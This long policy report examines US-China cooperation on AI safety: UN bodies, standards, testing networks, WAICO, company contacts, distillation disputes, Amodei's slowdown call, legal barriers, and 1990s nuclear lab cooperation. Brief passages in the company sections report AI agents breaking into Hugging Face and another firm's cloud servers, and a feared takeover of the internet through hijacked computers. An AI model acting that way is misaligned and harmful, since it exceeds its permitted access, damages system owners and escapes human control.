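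When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the US asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while China and most American allies voted in favour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese scientists, because members serve as individuals.

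The panel wrote its first report in three months and presented it in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The software work that AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

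There was still some politics. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, presented the part on governance. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report from Geneva, he also praised China for helping developing countries through the UN. State media had a reason to highlight that remark, but an American official who already doubted the panel's independence would have noticed it too.

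The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The US sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about growth and adoption. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, which describes "emerging convergence" on subjects such as AI's promise for development and the gaps in computing power and skills. A chair's summary does not require countries' consent, so it does not show that the US or China agrees with any of it.

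In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' priority favours China, which can offer training and free models, over the United States, whose delegation brought neither. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027, unless the Assembly extends it.

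### Standards bodies

Engineers from both countries have worked together on technical standards for longer and with less publicity. Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in 2018, under a chairman who worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

Each country takes part through its national standards organisation and has one vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Neither the US nor China has a veto, and each needs support from other countries to get its wording in or keep the other's out. A standard usually takes about three years.

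The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks, keeps records and schedules reviews. China has adopted it as a national standard, and Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025, so auditors in both countries can check companies against the same requirements. But the standard covers a company's procedures, and a company could comply and still release a dangerous model.

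Export controls disrupted this work. After the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details with Huawei staff present, and some held back. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing such exchanges for writing standards. It wanted to protect American influence, since Huawei's engineers would have kept attending even if Americans said less.

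The next test is AI agents. Some experts at a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues in July thought the two countries might split over standards for them. The US government is already preparing its own contributions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as testing, and passes them to standards bodies led by companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A split would matter for safety because defenders could not easily recognise a foreign agent if the two countries labelled agents differently.

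### The testing network that China is not in

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not take part.

The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, led by the United States. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that some members blocked a new name in summer 2025, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from theirs. Those members accepted a new name in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator.

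In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which is for independent testers. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose tests that fit the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and log the results. Shared methods matter because two laboratories that test the same model differently can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous.

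Chinese membership looks unlikely while the US is in the group. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that one purpose of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence". China has meanwhile started a similar effort. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research academy, at a meeting in Geneva in July, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation resources.

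Still, the network publishes its guide, so Chinese testers can use it without joining. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, and the guide would be a sensible starting point. American experts have already cleared it for release, and it looks less like an American demand because nine other members have agreed to it.

### Two opposed designs

The Chinese government wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the government published an action plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his own. The Chinese plan supports the UN panel and dialogue, standards work in ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. Trump's plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN.

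Chinese scholars have worked out the UN-centred design in more detail. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written with colleagues for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Their follow-up, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more practical. They examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

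China has also built its own body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among them. At the World AI Conference the next day, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and proposed cooperation with regional groups in Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) ("Agreement of 29 countries on a new organisation for international cooperation in AI").

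By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe is left behind"). No G7 or EU country had joined as of October, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Experts at the July discussion thought WAICO was mostly for show and that China's free models had done more for other countries than its diplomacy. Their view seems fair so far, though the offer of 5,000 training places matters to a ministry with no AI staff.

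Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI in his Shenzhen speech, but he also admitted that the technology, though "almost completely good", had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, he called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi that day, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. As at the UN in September, he rejected global rules but not a deal with China.

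The American alternative is the State Department's Pax Silica initiative, a group of invited partners that deals with supply chains for chips and AI. It had 24 signatories by June, including the EU. The pact that ten countries signed shortly before the Shenzhen summit came out of this initiative. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the US to join WAICO the same week. He probably did not expect the US to accept.

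Smaller countries need not choose. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

### Why governments like a crowd, and what they lose in it

A large forum lets a government appeal to many countries at once, which Xi could not have done in a closed meeting with Bessent. His speech in Shanghai reached official representatives, business leaders and scholars from more than 100 countries and international organisations, many of whom care more about affordable AI than about rogue models.

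Allies also matter in these bodies. China can expect to win most General Assembly votes on helping developing countries, so it wants decisions made there. The US lost the vote on the panel despite having five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers, so it has good reason to prefer bilateral talks or a group whose members it chooses.

Signing with many others also protects leaders from criticism at home. If Trump and Xi had signed the New Delhi text by themselves, critics in Congress would have asked what Trump had conceded. Hardly anyone asked when the text had 88 signatures.

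In large international bodies, governments mostly lose detail. A text that dozens of governments can accept has to leave out whatever any important member rejects, which is why the 2024 resolution does not cover military AI. Governments also lose secrecy. No American official will describe a flaw in an unreleased model to 163 delegations. Any member can also use its speaking time to raise other issues. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab. The meeting would not have given Chinese officials a chance to talk privately with Americans about military AI.

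These bodies are also slow. The UN first committed to the Dialogue in September 2024 and held the two-day meeting 22 months later, in July 2026. If the panel's estimate is right that the software work AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, that work grew between 9 and 45 times over the same period.

### Who gains, who pays, who can stop it and what it can deliver

China gains the most from large forums because its positions are popular there and require little of it. Countries without a leading AI company can be heard in these forums, as they will not be in the talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. American companies benefit from common standards because they sell in many markets, and the US government benefits from the testing network, where it works with friendly governments.

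The burdens are small and uneven. China funds conferences and training places, and companies pay the engineers who write standards. The US hurts its reputation when it votes almost alone, though the Trump administration does not seem to mind.

No single country can stop a General Assembly resolution, as the vote of 117 to 2 showed. But the US can make a global scheme nearly useless by ignoring it, because most of the computing power is American. China could similarly weaken any rule on open-weight models by ignoring it. Where a text requires consensus, one determined government can hold it up.

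By the end of 2027 these bodies could deliver a second scientific report that both governments' experts helped to write, more published methods for testing agents, and perhaps a common format for reporting incidents. Officials in the bilateral talks could use all of these, but they will not get limits on frontier models from the UN. The experts at the July discussion doubted that September's General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents with open-weight models. The two governments then announced their incident channel in Washington during Xi's visit, rather than at the UN.

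## Contacts between AI companies

A government can warn its rival only about incidents that developers have told it about. Direct contact between companies could be faster, because an engineer at OpenAI could call one at DeepSeek, but no two companies have publicly set up such a line. American and Chinese developers have met a few times, but they learn much more about each other from published papers and downloaded models.

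### Meetings between developers

The best-known meetings were in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them the following January. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere took part. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. DailyAI reports that Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not join them. Because no major Chinese developer took part, the meetings were closer to Track 2 dialogue than to contact between labs.

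The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that mostly works on conflicts in the Middle East, arranged the meetings. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) cites a participant who expected later rounds to deal with technical proposals for keeping AI systems within each society's laws and culture. The organisers had told American, British and Chinese officials about the talks in advance, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, so the talks were less secret than the headlines suggested. There is no public sign that the talks continued in 2025 or 2026.

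Some company staff also attend Track 2 meetings. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, attended the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024 and helped draft its statement on red lines for AI, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). He could explain how a large developer works, but the statement did not bind ByteDance.

The clearest case of joint work is a security standard for language models from September 2024. Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu developed it with Microsoft, Google and Meta through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based group. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes its aim as reducing risks in the AI supply chain, such as data leaks and tampering with models. These are ordinary business risks, which probably made the standard easier to agree on.

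In 2026 the two countries' companies mostly made their commitments separately. All six companies that signed the White House safety accord in September were American (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and several European experts contributed to a World Internet Conference report by Zeng and colleagues, published two months later. The report proposes joint work on safety tests and incident reports, but lists no American AI developer among its contributors.

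### Similar promises, made separately

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would describe the risks it considered intolerable and how it would test for them. If it could not keep a model's risks below its own limits, it would not develop or release the model. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

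Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. The Chinese signatories had not published comparable ones by the February 2025 deadline. That July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework. Its thresholds resemble those in the American documents, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

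In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find faults and protect data. They did not make the most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold.

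No inspector checks whether companies keep either set of promises. Each Seoul signatory also chooses its own limits, so CAISI's finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would help with cyberattacks does not prove that Zhipu broke its promise. The promises are still somewhat useful because journalists and customers can ask companies about specific commitments.

The American developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has no Chinese members. In 2025 its members agreed on a way to tell each other about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. A US-China company channel would do roughly the same. A Chinese developer that finds a weakness affecting all language models could not report it through the forum in the same way.

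### What downloads and papers reveal

Rivals can examine an open-weight model without meeting its developer. An American laboratory can run a Chinese model on its own computers and ask it about biological weapons without showing the Chinese developer the questions. It can also study the network's internal activity, and retrain the model without its safeguards to see what a criminal could get from it. But the laboratory usually cannot see the training data, and it can learn little from the weights about the developer's next model.

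Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites a report by Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads, more than American ones. Developers have built more than 113,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Many American companies run Chinese models, so American safety researchers have a practical reason to study them.

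Chinese researchers can study American open-weight models, such as those OpenAI released in August 2025, in the same way. For the strongest American models, they have to rely on what the developers publish, mainly long reports on pre-release tests. Researchers in both countries can read each other's papers, however. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's account of how it trained its R1 model to reason, along with safety tests. Researchers elsewhere had been reproducing the method since January.

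Companies can continue testing each other's models during a diplomatic crisis because nobody has to agree to a meeting. The main weakness of this kind of contact is that the tester has no duty to report its findings to the developer, and the developer has no duty to consider them. Reporting a flaw also helps less with an open-weight model than with a closed one. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers within hours, but DeepSeek can correct only its next release, not the copies people have already downloaded.

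### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers doing it with closed American models, against the terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

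The accusations do not show how much the Chinese models gained. If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. But good answers to difficult questions are most useful late in training, when a developer needs far less text, so the effect was not necessarily small.

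Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. In early September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency backed the distillation accusation in a joint advisory that called the Chinese efforts "aggressive, malicious". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the US of seeking a monopoly. Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but that does not answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

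The dispute over distillation also makes safety work harder. A Chinese researcher who wanted to test Claude's safeguards would send it thousands of difficult questions and record the answers, which is also how distillation starts. Anthropic could tell the two apart if it knew who was asking and why, but it would need contact with the researcher to find out.

### The September call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models in an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer. The other was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over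 the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the American think tank IFP.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer with access similar to an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would start at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei also wanted the US to keep its chip controls and act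 against distillation.

Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with him within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman did support a deal with China, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety.

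Trump refused, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The same day, he called Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, who was on stage, and told the audience that the fear of AI was a "hoax". He said the critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, possibly including China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

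The Chinese government did not see the call as a favour. Asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper *China Daily* described the three companies' position as a coordinated attempt to blunt China's advance, win friendly policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Trump and *China Daily* both suspected a hidden motive, but they disagreed about which country it would help.

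On the same day, however, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that also noted a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. It called for vigilance in case the technology moved faster than people could anticipate or control. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that officials wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Chinese officials thus shared some of Amodei's concerns, although their government rejected his proposed response.

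Chinese developers kept releasing models, including 16 in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to NDTV Profit. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected the slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Requiring outside testing before every release would also threaten the open releases that attracted users to these companies.

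At the end of November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed principles for an American law, including a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI. He still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, and he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Altman and Amodei both said their companies had slowed their internal work in recent months, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage.

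Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reported on 3 December that senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong had rejected the two companies' calls. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. He gave civil aviation as an example of an industry with strict safety rules that still innovates.

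Their position leaves more room for agreement than the headlines suggest. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent a similar danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. If he is right, a rule that applies only after a model has crossed them could come too late. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, and the panel saw room for the two countries to work together on this.

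### Concern, or the protection of a lead

Critics of Amodei's call point to the companies' commercial activity at the time. According to Global Times, his essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a share offering that would value it at about $2 trillion. The company had also signed contracts for enormous amounts of computing power, and OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to keep a vanishing market lead.

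Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in this reading, but some Americans share it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, spoke of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford the new rules. It also questions the independence of outside evaluators, because Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but thinks the company leading the race should not decide its speed.

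There is also good evidence that the warnings reflect real concern. Amodei asked the US Senate for testing and regulation in 2023, long before Anthropic was close to a share offering. The employees who signed the July letter were asking for limits on their own work. Altman put off OpenAI's share offering, calling one this year "ill-advised" while safety worries were growing. The delay would be surprising if the warnings were meant to impress investors.

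Amodei can sincerely fear that AI will get out of control and also believe that an American lead is part of the solution, which is what he wrote. The harder problem for Chinese readers is that, under his plan, China would accept a limit while the US kept restricting its access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on safety would look like under those conditions.

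The New Indian Express makes a similar objection, citing a race model in which a follower stops when it comes to see disaster as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. Sharing evidence of incidents could change the follower's view, but the essay had three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data. A narrower offer, such as the agreement not to use AI for biological weapons that formed the lowest level of Amodei's plan, would probably have done better because it would not require China to accept permanent second place.

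### Laws that limit what companies can share

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could violate it. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

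An American antitrust waiver would not protect Chinese companies at home. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology, with some exceptions, including for the public interest. An agreement between American and Chinese companies to slow AI development would therefore need permission from both governments. Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk. In 2014 American antitrust officials said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, because they do not involve prices or output.

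Under American export rules, telling a Chinese engineer how to make a controlled chip counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. Published information is generally exempt. Zhipu AI has been on the Commerce Department's blacklist since January 2025, so an American company would need a licence to send it almost any unpublished technical information. The rules can also interrupt security work. In 2019 they led an international association of emergency response teams to suspend Huawei.

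Companies have added restrictions of their own. OpenAI has blocked access to its API from China since July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by companies from China or other regions it does not support, wherever they operate. The bans make misuse and distillation harder, but they also stop Chinese safety teams from testing the models with permission.

Chinese law is at least as restrictive. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Companies need official approval to send important data abroad, and China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers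 to avoid travelling to the US, which would make even informal meetings harder.

### What companies could lawfully exchange

These laws still leave some useful exchanges open.

| What a company could share | Main legal obstacle | Why it might want to |
|---|---|---|
| News that its own agent broke into the other company's systems | Chinese limits on sending data abroad | The victim may otherwise suspect a state attack |
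| A flaw in the other company's model or software | A Chinese recipient must inform its government | The flaw may harm the finder's own customers |
| Methods for testing models | Few, once published | Results become comparable at little cost |
| Details of accounts used in an attack | Privacy law in both countries | Each company sees only part of the attack |
| Training plans and release dates | Antitrust law and export rules | Little reason without a wider agreement |

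Incident reports are the most urgent messages between AI companies. If an OpenAI agent entered Alibaba's cloud servers, OpenAI could alert Alibaba's security team within minutes, faster than through the two governments. American export rules on hacking tools make exceptions for reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it and for responding to an attack. A company might still hesitate, since its message could become evidence in a lawsuit or embarrass its government. An American company would also need legal advice before writing to Zhipu, which is on the US export blacklist.

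Companies already report flaws in each other's software, so reporting a flaw in a model would not be a large step. But under the Chinese reporting rule, an American company that describes a flaw to a Chinese one should assume that the Chinese government will read the report. This matters little if the flaw affects only the Chinese product, but if it also affects American products, the American company would want those repaired first.

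Test methods are the easiest to share. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, which revealed faults each company could work on. An American and a Chinese developer could do something similar by publishing their tests and running them on their own models. Each would have to trust the other's figures for closed models, but anyone could check the results for open models. The companies would leave out tests with dangerous biological content.

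Some attacks use models from both countries. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude to attack as many as 100 organisations. Anthropic could see what the hacker asked Claude. If the hacker used the Chinese models through their developers' own services, those developers could have seen the other requests. None of the companies would have known the whole plan, and a short warning from one to the others might have stopped the attacks sooner.

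### Who gains, who pays, who can stop it and what it can deliver

Customers and bystanders would gain most from direct contact between companies, because they suffer when a flaw or a stray AI agent goes unreported. American developers would have a quick way to explain an accident. Chinese developers would get early warning of weaknesses that may also affect their own models, as well as recognition as serious partners, which the distillation accusations have made harder to win.

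Talks between American and Chinese AI companies require only a few security staff, some legal advice and the occasional embarrassing admission. The political risk is larger. An American company that talks to DeepSeek could face questions in Congress about helping China, and a Chinese company could face questions from its regulators about what it sent abroad. A real slowdown in AI development would be a much greater sacrifice, especially for Chinese companies still trying to catch up and for any developer that needs new models to justify its investors' money.

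Either government can stop contacts between AI companies by blacklisting a company or warning its staff not to travel. Companies can also end the contacts themselves, and another round of accusations over fraudulent accounts might lead them to do so. A few large developers could not slow AI on their own. If the others agreed to slow down and DeepSeek did not, its next open-weight model would still be available worldwide.

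Within a year, willing companies could name security contacts, agree on a short form for incident reports and publish a common set of tests. A statement of approval from both governments would remove most of the legal doubt about these steps, and the two governments' September talks have made it easier to ask for one. Companies cannot slow the pace of development without laws in both countries, and both presidents have refused to consider a slowdown.

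## When nuclear weapons laboratories of rival states worked together

Engineers at American and Chinese AI companies have no regular way to work together on safety, but nuclear weapons designers in rival countries once had one. In the 1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories ran joint projects with colleagues in Russia and China while diplomats held their own talks on similar subjects. Participants called this lab-to-lab cooperation, with "lab" meaning a nuclear weapons laboratory.

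Much of the record comes from people who took part. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start both programmes, has written the most. The Russian programme also has a scholarly history, while staff of the American laboratories wrote most of the detailed accounts of the Chinese one.

### Guarding Russia's nuclear material

The collapse of the Soviet Union left a weakened state guarding large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials for nuclear bombs. In December 1991 Hecker suggested to the US Department of Energy, which owns the American laboratories, that joint research would make Russian weapons scientists less likely to sell their skills abroad. Energy Secretary James Watkins agreed. Early in 1992 the directors of two American and two Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, including the Russian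 ones in cities that Soviet maps had left out. Watkins limited the joint work to pure science, such as experiments with very strong magnetic fields, because diplomats were already negotiating about nuclear security.

Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* (2005) compares the two approaches using documents and interviews with Russians and Americans. The diplomats had about $10 million, but committees in several American agencies had to approve each position, so the two governments managed only about one significant exchange every few months. In September 1993 they agreed to protect a single production line, which handled uranium not enriched enough for a bomb. The agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site.

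In April 1994 Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, let the laboratories try. Hecker remembered Curtis saying that he would find the money and "we should just go do it". The Russian scientists got approval from their minister for atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, over a weekend of telephone calls, and within six weeks Hecker had signed six contracts. By the end of the year the scientists had spent less than $2 million and had largely secured a building at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow where only a decrepit fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected highly enriched uranium.

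An umbrella contract set the general terms, so the scientists did not have to renegotiate them for every project. The Americans paid for the work, the State Department cleared their travel, and each group of scientists persuaded its own government. Engineers installed barriers, alarms, radiation monitors at the doors and better systems for tracking the material. Half the equipment at the first demonstration was Russian, which helped Mikhailov win support for the idea at home. He moved the display to his office and showed it to hundreds of officials.

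American funding grew from more than $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997. By the end of 1996 the scientists were working at nine sites, including both of Russia's weapons design institutes. The diplomats' programme began work at 17 sites, but most of them held less material or did less sensitive work.

Russian law kept Americans out of the most secret buildings, so the scientists relied on what they called assurances. Russian officials certified the work in writing and sent technical reports, photographs and videos of the equipment in use. This let the Americans check, without going inside, how the Russians had used their help.

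### Why the Russian programme ended

Managers at the Energy Department thought a programme of this size needed standard rules. They complained that the scientists chose sites haphazardly and sometimes promoted their own laboratories' products. In 1997 they merged the scientists' and diplomats' programmes, and the next year they wrote new rules without consulting the Russians and applied them to projects already under way. Mikhailov resigned in 1998, and Russia's security service, newly under Vladimir Putin, tightened its control over foreign visitors.

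In 1999 the department demanded physical access to the six most sensitive weapons sites. When the Russians refused, it stopped signing new contracts there, even though the two governments formally accepted assurances that October. According to Talmadge, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the loose material in the former Soviet Union by 2005, after 13 years and more than $1 billion.

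Talmadge blames officials on both sides for taking over decisions that scientists had made well. The best evidence is a separate programme for the Russian navy, which scientists continued to run and which stayed effective through the same years and political quarrels. But the laboratory scientists she interviewed had reason to remember favourably the period when they were in charge. The early speed also depended on the Russian state being too weak to supervise Mikhailov, a weakness nobody would want to recreate.

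The scientists had achieved more than the diplomats while their governments were on fair terms, but most of their programme ended when relations broke down. In 2013 Russia ended the work with its defence ministry. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department cancelled visits it had agreed to in September 2013, as Physics World's *US-Russia tensions hit scientists* reported. In December 2014 Russia closed the sites of its state nuclear company, Rosatom, to joint work, and Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the department had requested for nuclear security in Russia that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). Some work continued at other Russian sites.

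Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, points out that none of the disasters people feared in the 1990s happened. Nobody stole a warhead, and Russia lost very little nuclear material. Russia's own guards and its economic recovery also helped, so how much the laboratories contributed is a matter of judgement, and Hecker was a participant.

### The exchange with China

Contact with Chinese weapons scientists began in 1978, when Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University, visited Los Alamos. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Yang then arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to become the first Westerner at China's nuclear test site. By Agnew's account, he walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. Five more Americans followed in 1990, three of whom worked on foreign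 intelligence analysis. An account published by AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, describes how such visits later helped the US estimate the force of China's tests more precisely.

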